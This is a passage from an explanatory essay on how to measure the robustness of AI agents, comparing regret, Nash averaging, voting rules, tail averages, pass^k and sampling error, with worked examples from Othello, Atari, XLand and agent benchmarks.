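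Percentage losses are unstable when the clean score is low, though. Hunyuan-3-High's 16% on Toolathlon comes from four successes in 25 tasks, with one attempt at each. With three successes, its loss would be 31% instead of 48%, and with five it would be 59%. Low clean scores also affect the average across models. The 26.4% loss for Toolathlon comes from comparing the models' average scores before and after perturbation. Averaging the ten models' individual percentage losses instead gives 29.9%, because some models with low clean scores lost a large share of their score.

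The drop in a model's score, whether in points or as a percentage, can't show which agent to use. Kimi-K3 lost the least of any model on APEX-Agents and DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost the most, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash still scored eight points higher on the perturbed tasks. Models are easier to compare when their clean scores are equal. Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max both scored 64.0 on the clean APEX-Agents tasks, then 54.1 and 36.4 on the perturbed ones, so Hunyuan-3-High did better on every measure.

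Xu and colleagues also read 30 attempts in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed a perturbed task after solving the clean one. In 27 of them, the transcript contains no remark that anything might be wrong. Perturbations can also lengthen successful attempts, an effect that success rates don't measure. When Hunyuan-3-High succeeded on a perturbed task, it used 73% more tokens on average than on a clean one. The median hardly changed, so a few very long attempts account for the increase.

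### Regret

Drops and ratios can't distinguish an agent that got worse from an environment that got harder. Regret addresses this by comparing the agent with the best result achievable in the same environment:

regret = *v*\* − *s*,

where *v*\* is the best achievable score and *s* is the agent's. Suppose a change lowers the best achievable success rate from 90% to 55%, and an agent falls from 80% to 50%. It has lost 30 points, but its regret has fallen from 10 to 5. If another change makes the task easier, so that the best rate rises from 85% to 100% while the agent stays at 80%, its drop is 0 and its ratio is 1. But its regret rises from 5 to 20, which reveals the missed opportunity that the ratio hides in Freeway.

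Regret has the same units as the original score, so it needs rescaling if some environments are scored in discs and others in points. Dividing it by the gap between the best possible score and the random score gives a reversed version of the random-to-expert formula, in which the best possible score replaces the expert's. The result is 0 for perfect performance and 1 for random performance.

Ranking agents by average regret gives the same order as ranking them by average score, because regret is each agent's score subtracted from the same best result in each environment. Regret can change the order only with other ways of combining the results, such as ranking agents by their largest regret.

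The main difficulty is finding *v*\*. A program can calculate it exactly in a small grid world, but in Othello an evaluator may have to estimate it with the strongest available program, which could still be well short of perfect. If that program's score on some board is 10 points below *v*\*, every agent's regret on that board will be 10 points too low. The agents can still be compared on that board, but it will look easier than it is.

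The evaluator must also decide what the ideal player knows. In Reverse Othello, a player who knows the goal can try to lose discs from the first move, while even an excellent learner may have to finish a game to discover it. Regret measured against the informed player includes losses that no learner could have avoided. The best learner with the same budget would be a fairer reference, but its score is much harder to calculate.

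For navigation tests, Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, describe a score that is 0 if the agent fails to reach its goal and ℓ/max(*p*, ℓ) if it succeeds, where ℓ is the length of the shortest possible path and *p* is the length of the path the agent took. An agent that reaches its goal in 25 metres when the shortest path is 10 metres scores 0.4. The evaluator can work out the shortest path from a map, but an agent without the map loses points for exploring.

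### Weak agents and disruptive environments

With results from several agents, an evaluator can estimate how much of a low score comes from the environment. A simple method predicts each score by adding the agent's average to the environment's average and subtracting the overall average. In the Othello table from the first section, agent A averages 62, the two agents average 35 in Reverse Othello, and the overall average is 63.5. The predicted score for A in Reverse Othello is 33.5, but A scores only 10.

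Balduzzi and colleagues show that averages explain a table completely only if every score equals the agent's skill minus the environment's difficulty. A scores 23.5 points below what this pattern predicts for it on Reverse Othello. With only two agents, B must then score 23.5 points above its own prediction, so we can't tell from the table whether A is unusually bad at Reverse Othello or B is unusually good. Results from more agents would help distinguish the two.

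*Characterizing Robustness of Strategies to Novelty in Zero-Sum Open Worlds* (Kejriwal, Thomas and Li, 2026) separates the two effects with different measures. It tests 30 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose whether to cooperate or defect, under 20 changes to the payoffs. It also tests ten poker strategies under five rule changes, such as swapping the players' hands. None of the strategies could adapt to the new rules.

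Each agent is scored relative to an opponent. In poker, for example, a player's score is its share of the cash at the end, so the two players' scores add up to 1. An agent's robustness to a change is its average score against all the others after the change. A change's impact is the average absolute difference it makes to scores across all pairings. In the prisoner's dilemma, strategies that always cooperated or always defected had robustness values from about 0.35 to 0.65, while variants of tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, stayed within a narrow range. In poker, swapping hands had an impact of about 0.09, the largest of the five changes.

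The poker player that chose its actions at random had the highest average robustness. Kejriwal and colleagues suggest that rule changes have little effect on a player with no pattern to disrupt. But even before any change, one of the most elaborate strategies kept only 24% of the cash against the random player, and another also struggled against it. The robustness measure is the average score after a change, with no comparison to the baseline, so it includes some success that the random player already had.

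Relative scores work well across different payoff units, since multiplying every payoff by 100 left the results unchanged. But they don't reflect changes that help or hurt everyone equally. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, both players got 60 if they made the same choice and 20,000 if they made different ones. Every agent scored 0.5 because the two players always received equal amounts. A pair that always made different choices would earn over 300 times as much as a pair that always matched, although Kejriwal and colleagues conclude that strategy no longer affected the payoff.

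### Ranks and votes

Ranks avoid the problem of units because they use only the order of the agents in each environment. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) treats each environment as a voter that ranks the agents, and combines the rankings with methods designed for elections. Boxing and Kangaroo then count equally, whatever the scale of their scores.

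Ranks ignore the size of the difference between scores. In the Othello table, agent A beats agent B in three of the five environments, so A wins a majority vote. But A scores only 15 and 10 in the other two, where B scores 60. An evaluator who wants to avoid severe failures would choose the wrong agent by this method.

Under some voting methods, adding an agent can change the winner, even if the new agent is worse than an existing one in every environment. In a Borda count, an agent gets one point for each rival it beats in an environment. With only A and B in the table, A wins by 3 points to 2. Suppose B's developers enter a second version whose score is one point lower than B's in every environment. A beats both versions in three environments and loses to both in two, so it gets 6 points. B beats its weaker version in all five environments and A in two, so it gets 7 points and wins.

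Lanctot and colleagues therefore look for methods with three properties. An agent that beats each rival in more environments than it loses should win. Near-copies of an agent shouldn't change the ranking. If two separate sets of environments favour the same agent, the combined set should favour it too. They prefer a method called maximal lotteries, which has all three properties because it can return probabilities instead of a single winner. If three agents beat one another in a cycle by equal margins, each gets a probability of one third. In the Othello example, the method would choose A with or without the extra version of B, but it still doesn't account for A's severe failures.

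When nine voting methods were used to rank eight agents by their published results in 54 Atari games, an agent called Rainbow came first under all nine. Another agent, A3C, ranged from second when only first places counted to fifth under the Borda count, which takes every rank into account, because it won many games outright but did worse in others. Counting only first places favours specialists, so it is a poor way to measure robustness.

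Rating systems have a similar weakness. Elo, the rating system used in chess, predicts the result of a match from the difference between the players' ratings. In an example from Lanctot and colleagues, one agent beats another 90% of the time, but Elo predicts only 63% once the table includes ten copies of a third agent.

### Nash averaging

Duplicated environments can change a ranking even if all the scores share a scale. In the Othello table, B's mean is 65 and A's is 62. Including the ordinary board twice raises A's mean to 68.3 and B's to 65.8, which puts A ahead. Duplicates in real evaluations are harder to spot, because boards that look different can test the same skill.

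Balduzzi and colleagues propose Nash averaging to deal with this. It is based on a game in which one player chooses weights for the agents to maximize the average score, while the other chooses weights for the environments to minimize it. At equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing their weights. Each agent's Nash average is its mean score under the equilibrium environment weights. If several equilibria exist, the method uses the one that spreads the weight most evenly.

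In the Othello table, Nash averaging puts half of the weight on Reverse Othello and half on the board where captures pass over blocked cells. B's Nash average is 60 and A's is 12.5. Adding copies of the ordinary board no longer changes these averages because that board has no weight.

Nash averaging can also compare agents that play one another. Suppose that, as in rock-paper-scissors, agent A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each winning 99% of those games. If a copy of C joins, A's average win rate falls to 34% and B's rises to 66%. Nash averaging splits C's weight between the two copies and still rates all the agents equally.

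Nash averaging still needs a common scale when it compares agents across environments instead of against one another. Lanctot and colleagues point out that with raw Atari scores, Nash averaging would put all its weight on Skiing, where every score is a large negative number. After they rescaled each game from 0 to 1, it used four of the 54 games and produced a four-way tie for first place.

Adding a human player and a random one led Nash averaging to use a different set of four games, with only Breakout in both sets. The human replaced one of the agents that had tied for first. The voting methods kept the original eight agents in almost the same order.

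Such ties need cautious interpretation because all the agents with weight at equilibrium must have the same Nash average. Balduzzi and colleagues also found that human performance tied with that of the best Atari agents, and suggested that agents hadn't yet surpassed people, but this tie is partly a consequence of the method. They acknowledge that a small change in the scores can abruptly change the weights, and that the user no longer controls the weights.

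Duplicate environments are sometimes worth counting. If an agent will meet one kind of environment ten times as often as another, including ten copies of it may be a sensible way to represent that. The scores alone don't show whether copies are deliberate or accidental, so the evaluator still has to choose the weights.

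## Averages, worst cases and the measures between them

Once an agent's scores share a scale, the evaluator has to reduce its row of the score table to one or a few numbers. The choice of measure can decide which agent looks more robust, as *The Expanded Othello AI Arena* shows. Its two baseline agents, Adaptive Minimax and PPO, each played a random opponent under eight winning conditions that they had to infer. The percentages below are averages over seven board layouts, and the remaining games were losses.

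| Winning condition | Adaptive Minimax wins | Adaptive Minimax draws | PPO wins | PPO draws |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| More discs | 95.7% | 1.4% | 78.6% | 2.9% |
| More discs, but only 50–80% | 54.3% | 35.7% | 68.6% | 10.0% |
| More discs, but only 50–60% | 19.3% | 73.6% | 23.6% | 52.9% |
| More discs, 10-turn limit | 90.0% | 6.4% | 61.4% | 20.0% |
| Fewer discs | 94.3% | 2.1% | 75.0% | 2.9% |
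| Fewer discs, but only 20–50% | 77.9% | 16.4% | 70.7% | 9.3% |
| Fewer discs, but only 40–50% | 18.6% | 72.9% | 26.4% | 57.9% |
| Fewer discs, 10-turn limit | 84.3% | 12.1% | 65.7% | 18.6% |

The next table combines each agent's eight win rates in nine ways. The scores run from the lowest, *x*₁, to the highest, *x*ₙ.

| Measure | Calculation | Adaptive Minimax | PPO |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Mean | (*x*₁ + … + *x*ₙ)/*n* | 66.8 | 58.8 |
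| Median | Middle score, or the mean of the middle two | 81.1 | 67.2 |
| Geometric mean | (*x*₁ × … × *x*ₙ)^(1/*n*) | 56.5 | 54.0 |
| 20th percentile | Lowest score with at least 20% of scores at or below it | 19.3 | 26.4 |
| Tail average, worst quarter | (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/2 when *n* = 8 | 19.0 | 25.0 |
| Minimum | *x*₁ | 18.6 | 23.6 |
| Share of conditions at 60 or above | Number that qualify, divided by *n* | 62.5% | 75% |
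| Share of conditions at 80 or above | Number that qualify, divided by *n* | 50% | 0% |
| Mean minus spread | Mean − standard deviation | 36.6 | 38.6 |

PPO has a lower mean than Adaptive Minimax but a higher minimum, because it does worse in most conditions and better in the hardest ones. The minima differ by only 5 points, so replaying the games could reverse their order, but the two measures could still disagree however many games were played.

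### Whether a draw counts as a failure

PPO has the higher minimum when a draw counts the same as a loss, but Adaptive Minimax has the higher minimum whenever a draw is worth more than a quarter of a win. If a draw counts as half a win, the minimum is 55.1 for Adaptive Minimax and 50.1 for PPO, and the averages of their two worst conditions are 55.6 and 52.7.

Adaptive Minimax also lost less often than PPO under every condition. Its highest loss rate was 10.0%, compared with 23.6% for PPO. Adaptive Minimax is therefore the more robust agent for someone who mainly wants to avoid losing, but someone who needs wins under the narrowest conditions has some reason to choose PPO. Evaluators have to decide what counts as failure before choosing between a mean and a minimum.

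The results also depend on the opponent. Against the planning program MCTS-100, Adaptive Minimax won more often than PPO under all eight conditions. Its mean win rate was 44.7%, compared with 11.6% for PPO, and its minimum was 8.6%, compared with 2.9%.

### What the averages assume

The mean treats all environments as equally likely unless the evaluator weights them differently. It also treats every point as equally valuable, so a 10-point gain in an easy environment offsets a 10-point loss in one where the agent was already failing. This is reasonable for an agent that does many small jobs, if someone can easily redo the ones it gets wrong.

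A rising mean can hide losses on particular tasks. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) compared the language model Qwen-3.8-27b before and after extra training on business tasks. The model's mean success rate on 104 banking-support tasks rose from 47.9% to 62.4%, but its observed success rate fell on 28 of them. Some of those declines may be due to chance, but a bank that mostly needed those 28 tasks might still have been better off with the old version.

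Frequent small harms and rare large ones can also have the same mean. Rabanser and colleagues multiply the share of tasks in which an agent breaks a rule by the average severity of the violations, and subtract the result from 1 to get a safety score. A low-severity violation counts as 0.25 and a high-severity one as 1. An agent with low-severity violations in 4% of tasks therefore scores 0.99, as does an agent with high-severity violations in 1%. Rabanser and colleagues keep this score out of their overall reliability average because good results on other measures could hide rare catastrophes.

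The median limits the influence of extreme scores. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which introduced a widely used set of Atari games for testing agents, compared five learning methods. One of them, LSH, scored far higher than the others on one version of the mean, entirely because of its score in one game, Zaxxon. The median removed that effect. But the median is equally insensitive to very low scores, so it is a poor measure of robustness on its own. Adaptive Minimax would still have a median of 81.1 if it lost every game in its three worst conditions.

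The geometric mean depends on proportional changes, so raising one score from 10 to 20 helps as much as raising another from 40 to 80. When the scores are chances of success, their product also has a meaning. Multiplying the eight win rates gives the chance of winning all eight games if the agent plays one under each condition, assuming the games are independent and each layout is chosen at random. That chance is about 1.0% for Adaptive Minimax and 0.7% for PPO, and the geometric mean is its eighth root. If any score is zero, the geometric mean is zero.

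Counting the environments above a threshold treats a narrow miss the same as a complete failure and gives no credit for exceeding the threshold. This is appropriate when the threshold is a real requirement, such as a minimum level of service in a contract. If the threshold is arbitrary, its value can determine which agent ranks higher. PPO reaches 60% in more of the Othello conditions than Adaptive Minimax does, but Adaptive Minimax reaches 80% in four conditions and PPO in none.

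*Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for agents that carry out tasks with software, counts a task as reliably passed if the agent scores at least 0.75 on every trial. The paper also tested how changing this threshold affected the ranking of models. Thresholds between 0.70 and 0.80 gave similar rankings, with a rank correlation of at least 0.89, but at 0.90 the correlation fell to 0.74. Evaluators who use a threshold can easily repeat this check.

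### Low spread alone rewards failure

The simplest formula for Kim's adaptation robustness would measure how little an agent's scores vary between stages. In the games against MCTS-100, the standard deviation of the win rates was 7.5 points for PPO and 21.8 for Adaptive Minimax. By that formula, PPO would be much more robust, even though it won less often than Adaptive Minimax under every condition. An agent that never won would get a perfect score, as it would with the repeatability formula that Rabanser and colleagues use.

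Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean is better, because the level of the scores then counts too:

score = mean − λ × standard deviation,

where a larger λ penalises spread more heavily. Against the random opponent, Adaptive Minimax comes out ahead if λ is below about 0.8 and PPO if it is above. No fact about Othello determines the right value, so the evaluator has to choose it.

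This formula can also give an agent a lower result after it improves. Suppose an agent scores 50 in each of four environments, so its result with λ = 1 is 50. If it learns to score 100 in one of them, its mean rises to 62.5, but its standard deviation rises from 0 to 21.7 and the result falls to 40.8. This happens because unusually good scores raise the standard deviation just as unusually bad ones do. Penalising only shortfalls from a fixed target avoids this.

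### Percentiles over many tasks

When an agent is tested in thousands of environments, a low percentile of its scores can describe its weaker performance without depending on the single worst result. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) used percentiles to evaluate agents trained in XLand, a simulated 3D world with automatically generated terrain and games. The test set had 1,678 combinations of a world and a game, each with seven sets of other players, for 11,746 tasks.

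"Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents" divides the agent's score in each game by an estimate of the best achievable score, based on a mixture of trained agents. It then reports every whole percentile of these scores from 0, the minimum, to 50, the median. It stops at the median so that an expert at fewer than half of the games doesn't look better than an agent with broader ability. It also reports participation, the share of tasks in which the agent gets any reward.

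| XLand agent | Participation | 10th percentile | Median |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| After two generations of training | 91% | 23% | 79% |
| After five generations | 95% | 82% | 112% |

The median can exceed 100% because the reference is only an estimate of the best score. Both agents scored zero in some tasks, so the minimum would have shown no progress, although the 10th percentile more than tripled. The final agent scored above zero in every task that people could solve, so some of the tasks where it scored zero may have been impossible.

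Stooke and colleagues count one agent as better than another only if its score is at least as high at every percentile and higher at one or more. This rule prevents a success elsewhere from offsetting a severe failure, but it leaves many pairs of agents unranked. For example, it cannot rank Adaptive Minimax against PPO, because PPO scores higher at the low percentiles and Adaptive Minimax scores higher at the median. When Stooke and colleagues had to select one agent to teach the next generation, they used a single measure, which was participation for the first two generations and the 10th percentile for the later ones.

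*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) tested a later XLand agent, AdA, on 1,000 unseen tasks. AdA had between one and 13 trials at each task, and only the last trial counted. The score was AdA's reward divided by the best reward of a version of AdA given extra training on the test tasks. The paper reports the median and the 20th percentile of these scores. A 20th percentile of 0.5 means the agent scores at least 0.5 on 80% of the tasks.

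Larger versions of AdA scored higher, especially at the 20th percentile, which suggests that they could adapt to a wider range of tasks and weren't just improving on those they already did well. To rank agents on a smaller set of hand-made tasks, the researchers took the median score over tasks for each number of trials, then applied Nash averaging across the numbers of trials. Under this method, an agent that does better than another on the first trial but worse on the eighth ties with it.

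A percentile doesn't measure how low the scores below it fall. An agent whose 20th-percentile score is 0.5 might score 0.49 or 0 on its worst tasks.

### Averaging the worst results

The tail average fills in that gap by taking the mean over a fixed worst share of environments. Its other name is conditional value at risk (CVaR), a term from finance. Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, give a general definition. For a share α, it is the largest value, over all possible *b*, of

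*b* − (1/α) × (average shortfall below *b*),

where scores above *b* have a shortfall of zero. With α = 1 this is the ordinary mean, and as α approaches zero it approaches the minimum. The definition also handles fractions of an environment. The worst 20% of eight conditions is 1.6 conditions, so it counts the worst condition fully and the next one at 0.6 of its weight, which gives 18.9 for Adaptive Minimax and 24.7 for PPO.

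Choosing α means deciding how wrong the assumed mix of environments could be. The average over the worst quarter is the lowest mean possible if environments can be up to four times as common as assumed. An evaluator who trusts the mix completely can use the mean, and one who knows nothing about it has a reason to use the minimum. Most evaluators are in between, so a tail average is usually a better main measure of robustness than either extreme.

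Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, used tail averages to compare ways of training agents to find a goal. They generated 10,000 random levels in which the goal was reachable and ran each agent ten times on every level. They picked the α% of levels where it did worst, ran it on those levels again and averaged the new results. Reusing the first runs would make the average too low, because the agent may have done badly on some of those levels only through bad luck.

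Rutherford and colleagues developed a method that trains agents on levels they solve sometimes but not always. In JaxNav, where a simulated robot navigates with laser range readings, all the training methods had similar success rates over the full set of levels, but this one was clearly better on the levels where agents did worst. In Minigrid, a set of grid-world mazes, most methods did about equally well on the usual hand-designed test levels, and this method was again better on the random levels where agents did worst. Averages or the standard test levels alone would not have shown these differences.

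Each agent in this test has its own worst levels, so two agents' tail averages may come from entirely different mazes. Rutherford and colleagues therefore also compared the methods level by level.

### When the order of calculation matters

Many evaluations have several variants of each task. The evaluator can take the worst variant of each task and then average over tasks, or average over tasks for each variant and then take the worst average. In this invented example, an agent attempts two tasks under three conditions.

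| Task | Original | New layout | New rule |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Task 1 | 80 | 90 | 20 |
| Task 2 | 80 | 20 | 90 |
| Average | 80 | 55 | 55 |

The agent's worst result on each task is 20, so the average of its worst results is also 20. Averaging each variant's results over all tasks, then taking the lowest of those averages, gives 55. The first figure measures how the agent performs when it meets each task in the variant it handles worst, and the second measures how it performs under the single change that does the most damage overall. The first can never be higher than the second, and they are equal only if one variant is among the worst for every task.

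The Othello minimum of 18.6% is of the second kind, because it is the average win rate over seven layouts under the worst condition. If different layouts have different worst conditions, the average of each layout's worst result is lower. The lowest of the 56 individual win rates could be lower still.

For each goal, XLand's formula averages the agent's reward over worlds and takes the minimum over the other players and their goals. It then calculates percentiles. A poor result with one type of partner therefore lowers the score for that goal, but averaging can hide a poor result in one world.

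*Reliable Evaluation of AI Agents for Investment Research* (2026), which compares agents on 62 tasks, warns that the improvement in a percentile differs from the percentile of the improvements. Suppose an agent's scores on three tasks change from 10, 50 and 90 to 50, 90 and 10. The median score is still 50, but the median change is a gain of 40, even though the score on the third task fell by 80.

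### Succeeding every time

Evaluators of language-model agents often report pass^*k*, the chance that an agent succeeds on all of *k* independent attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. *τ-bench* (2024) proposed it for work such as customer service, where an agent needs to be right every time. The older measure pass@*k* is the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts, which suits programming problems where a test can pick out the correct answer.

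If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* attempts at a task, the estimate of pass^*k* is

C(*c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. This is the share of all groups of *k* attempts in which every attempt succeeded. In an example from *AgentWorld* (2026), an agent that succeeds in eight of ten trials has an estimated pass^8 of 1/45, or 2.2%.

*AgentWorld* interprets this as a 2.2% chance that eight users in a row will have a good experience, but ten trials can't support such a precise claim. If the true success rate is 80%, the chance of eight successes in a row is 0.8⁸, or 16.8%. With ten trials, the estimate of pass^8 can only be 0%, 2.2%, 20% or 100%, so any single estimate is very rough, although the average over many evaluations is correct. Milletarì and Kundu show that raising the observed success rate to the power *k* instead gives estimates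 that are too high on average. For an agent with a true rate of 80%, they would average about 29% with ten trials.

*Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks, points out that pass^*k* predicts success on new attempts only if the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. An adaptive agent may not meet these conditions, because it may do better on the second attempt if it remembers the first. The evaluator must either clear the agent's memory between attempts or measure its improvement with an adaptation curve.

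Succeeding *k* times in one environment is different from succeeding once in each of *k* environments. Two invented agents, M and N, both have an average success rate of 60% over five environments. M always succeeds in three of them and never in the other two, while N succeeds 60% of the time in each.

| Measure | Agent M | Agent N |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mean success rate | 60% | 60% |
| pass^5 | 60% | 7.8% |
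| Chance of succeeding once in all five environments | 0% | 7.8% |
| Lowest success rate | 0% | 60% |

M is far better by pass^5, but N is better by both measures of performance across environments. Pass^5 must be calculated separately for each environment, because raising the overall 60% to the fifth power gives 7.8% for both agents and hides the difference between them.

The same contrast appears in the Othello results. If games are independent and each uses a random layout, Adaptive Minimax has about a 27% chance of winning eight games in a row under one randomly chosen condition, but about a 1% chance of winning one game under each of the eight conditions.

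Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent like M is easier to manage, because developers can find the tasks it fails and add safeguards. That is true when the same tasks recur. In an unseen environment, nobody knows beforehand whether M will always succeed or always fail, so pass^*k* is a poor measure of robustness across environments.

*SEATauBench* (2026), which tests customer-service agents in Southeast Asian languages, defines robustness as pass^3 divided by the success rate on a single attempt. This ratio is the chance that two more attempts will succeed after one success. An agent that always solves the same tenth of the tasks and never solves the rest gets a perfect 1, so a high ratio, like low spread, does not show that an agent performs well.

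### The case for the worst case

The minimum requires no estimate of how often each environment will occur. Stooke and colleagues note that it is a lower limit on the average for any mix of the same environments. If the measured rates are accurate, Adaptive Minimax's expected win rate against the random opponent is at least 18.6% in any mix of the eight Othello conditions. Ranking agents by their minimum, a rule called maximin, makes most sense when an adversary can choose the environment or when a single failure would do irreversible harm.

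This guarantee covers only the environments in the test. In *Invariant Policy Learning*, Saengkyongam, Thams and colleagues (2021) wanted one that extends to unseen environments, for problems such as choosing drug doses for patients at a new hospital. They score a decision rule by its worst average result over all possible environments. To cover unseen ones, they assume that hospitals differ in their patients but that the same treatment has the same effect on the same kind of patient. Changing what counts as winning at Othello breaks an assumption like this. Without such an assumption, the lowest score in a test can show only that an agent's worst case is at least that bad.

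The minimum can also be useless for comparing agents. If one environment is impossible, every agent scores zero there, so they all tie on the minimum however much they differ elsewhere. The XLand paper avoids the minimum as its main target for this reason.

A single rare environment can determine the worst-case score, even when every environment is possible. An agent that scores 90 in 999 environments and 10 in one has a lower minimum than an agent that scores 11 in all 1,000. Few people would choose the second agent unless a score of 10 meant disaster. The average over the worst 1% of environments is 82 for the first agent and 11 for the second, which is much closer to how most people would judge them.

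The minimum also depends on the number of environments tested, because adding environments can lower it but never raise it. A developer could therefore improve an agent's worst-case score by testing it in fewer environments. The lowest measured score is partly due to bad luck, and that effect grows with the number of environments.

### Minimising the largest regret

Regret is the gap between an agent's score and the best achievable score in the same environment. Using regret solves the problem of impossible environments. Under a rule called minimax regret, the evaluator chooses the agent whose largest regret is smallest, rather than the agent with the highest minimum score. In an invented example, agents J and L play in four environments, one of them impossible.

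| Environment | Best achievable | J's score | L's score | J's regret | L's regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary board | 95 | 90 | 60 | 5 | 35 |
| Blocked cells | 80 | 70 | 55 | 10 | 25 |
| New capture rule | 60 | 45 | 50 | 15 | 10 |
| Impossible board | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both agents have a minimum score of 0. J's largest regret is 15 and L's is 35, so J does better on that measure. The impossible board adds no regret for either agent, so it can't affect the comparison.

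Researchers who generate training environments automatically have used the same idea. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) uses a program to design environments for an agent to learn in. If the program were rewarded for making the agent score badly, it could build a maze with no exit. The method therefore adds a second agent and rewards the program for the gap between the two agents' scores. The program then gets no reward for an impossible maze, because neither agent can solve it.

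However, the second agent's score is only a stand-in for the best achievable score. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) explains that the true regret is generally unknowable without an oracle that supplies the best result for each level. Rutherford and colleagues found that two common estimates of regret tracked an agent's success rate instead, so training methods kept returning to levels the agent could already solve.

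They also trained agents with an exact version of regret for JaxNav. The best possible success rate on a solvable level is 100%, so regret there is the agent's failure rate. This worked well when they excluded unsolvable levels, but otherwise the formula gave every unsolvable level the maximum regret and the agents did poorly. Minimax regret therefore deals with impossible environments only if the evaluator can recognise them. Checking for a path through a maze is easy, but proving that nobody could win on a strange Othello board may be hard.

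Regret that no learner could have avoided can also cause ties. Suppose an agent gets one try at choosing between two unmarked doors. A player who knows the correct door scores 100, but no agent can guarantee an expected score above 50. Agents that guess at random therefore all have an expected regret of 50. If that is the largest regret for each of them, they all tie, just as an impossible environment ties them on minimum score. Measuring regret against the best possible learner would avoid this tie.

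Minimax regret is also sensitive to rare cases, since one unusual environment can determine the largest regret. An evaluator can reduce that environment's influence by averaging regret over a fixed share of environments, chosen as those with the largest regret. For solvable levels with pass-or-fail results, regret equals the failure rate, so this average gives the same ranking as the tail average that Rutherford and colleagues used.

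## How many environments and runs are enough

All of these measures are calculated from scores that would vary if the evaluator repeated the test. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of work in business software, one model's scores ranged from 0 to 0.679 across three runs of the same task, although the software started in the same state each time. Choosing different tasks would also have changed the model's results. Before concluding that one agent is more robust than another, an evaluator has to estimate how much of the difference in their scores could be due to chance.

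### Two sources of error

Suppose an evaluator draws *M* environments at random from a large collection and runs an agent *N* times in each. The measured success rate may differ from the agent's true average over the collection because the draw happened to include unusually easy or hard environments, or because the agent was lucky or unlucky in its runs. Milletarì and Kundu show that the variance of the measured average is

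(τ² + *w*/*N*)/*M*,

where τ² is the variance of the agent's true success rates across environments. The other quantity, *w*, is the variance of a single run, which is *p*(1 − *p*) in an environment with true success rate *p*, averaged over environments. The square root of the whole expression is the standard error. Adding runs reduces only the second term, while adding environments reduces both.

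Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks, with true success rates drawn at random between 0 and 100%, and ran each task 20 times. The average success rate was 48.3%, with a standard error of 7.3 points. Treating the 400 runs as 400 different tasks gives a standard error of 2.5 points, about a third of the correct value. Adding more runs per task keeps shrinking the incorrect figure but barely changes the correct one.

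An evaluator can get the standard error without estimating τ² or *w* by averaging the runs within each environment, taking the standard deviation of those *M* averages and dividing by √*M*. This works because the spread of the averages already reflects both kinds of luck.

This is the right error for a claim about the whole collection. If the claim covers only the environments in the test, τ² drops out, and adding runs can shrink the error toward zero. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent attempted 128 tasks four times each in each of two sessions. It solved 83 of the tasks in none of its eight runs and ten in all eight, so most of the variation was between tasks. The standard error of one session's success rate is 1.0 points for predicting how the agent would do on the same 128 tasks again. For 128 new tasks of the same kind, the formula above gives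 about 3.0 points. The usual calculation, which treats all 512 runs as independent, gives 1.75 points, which is too high for the same tasks and too low for new ones.

### Dividing a fixed number of runs

A hypothetical agent succeeds 60% of the time on average, and its true success rates have a standard deviation of 30 points across environments, so τ² is 0.09 and *w* is 0.15. The table shows the standard error for different ways of dividing 400 runs.

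| Environments | Runs in each | Standard error |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 400 | 1 | 2.4 points |
| 100 | 4 | 3.6 points |
| 40 | 10 | 5.1 points |
| 20 | 20 | 7.0 points |
| 10 | 40 | 9.7 points |

With only ten environments, the standard error would still be 9.5 points after an unlimited number of runs.

The same reasoning applies to variants of a single task. Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *A Jagged Frontier*, tested coding agents on software bugs after rewriting the surrounding code without changing what it does, for example by renaming variables or adding code that never runs. They ran each agent 20 times on the original code and once on each of 20 random rewrites. Using a new rewrite for each run captures differences in difficulty between rewrites as well as chance variation in the agent's results, whereas repeating one rewrite would capture only the chance variation.

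One run per environment isn't always best, though. It can't show whether a failure came from a hard environment or from bad luck, so it is little use for finding an agent's weak spots. New environments may also take a lot of resources to build and check. If each takes as many resources as *c* runs, about √(*cw*/τ²) runs per environment will give the most precise estimate of the mean for a given total. For the invented agent, this is five runs per environment if building an environment takes as many resources as 15 runs.

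When the set of environments is fixed, extra runs are most useful where the results are least predictable. Of 42 robot tasks, *JustRUA* (2026) ran the 23 with the most variable scores on four layouts each and the other 19 on one. Each task counted equally in the average, and the overall score varied less over these 111 runs than over 126 runs divided evenly among the tasks. However, the allocation was based on one configuration's results. A task that this configuration always fails might be unpredictable for a better agent, which would then need more runs on it.

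### Comparing agents in the same environments

To compare two agents, evaluators should run both in the same environments and calculate the difference between their scores in each one. A hard environment tends to lower both scores, so much of its effect cancels out. The standard error of the average difference is the standard deviation of these differences divided by √*M*, where *M* is the number of environments.

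With the 128 coding tasks, the standard error of the difference between two equally good agents' scores would be about 4.3 points if they were tested on separate samples, and 1.4 points if both attempted the same tasks and had the same chance of solving each one. Using the same tasks helps less when the agents are good at different things, because the difference between them then varies more from task to task.

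A rough guide to the number of environments needed is

*M* ≈ 8(*s*/*d*)²,

where *s* is the standard deviation of the differences and *d* is the true average difference. This gives about an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If *s* is 40 points, detecting a 10-point difference takes about 130 environments and detecting a 5-point difference takes about 510.

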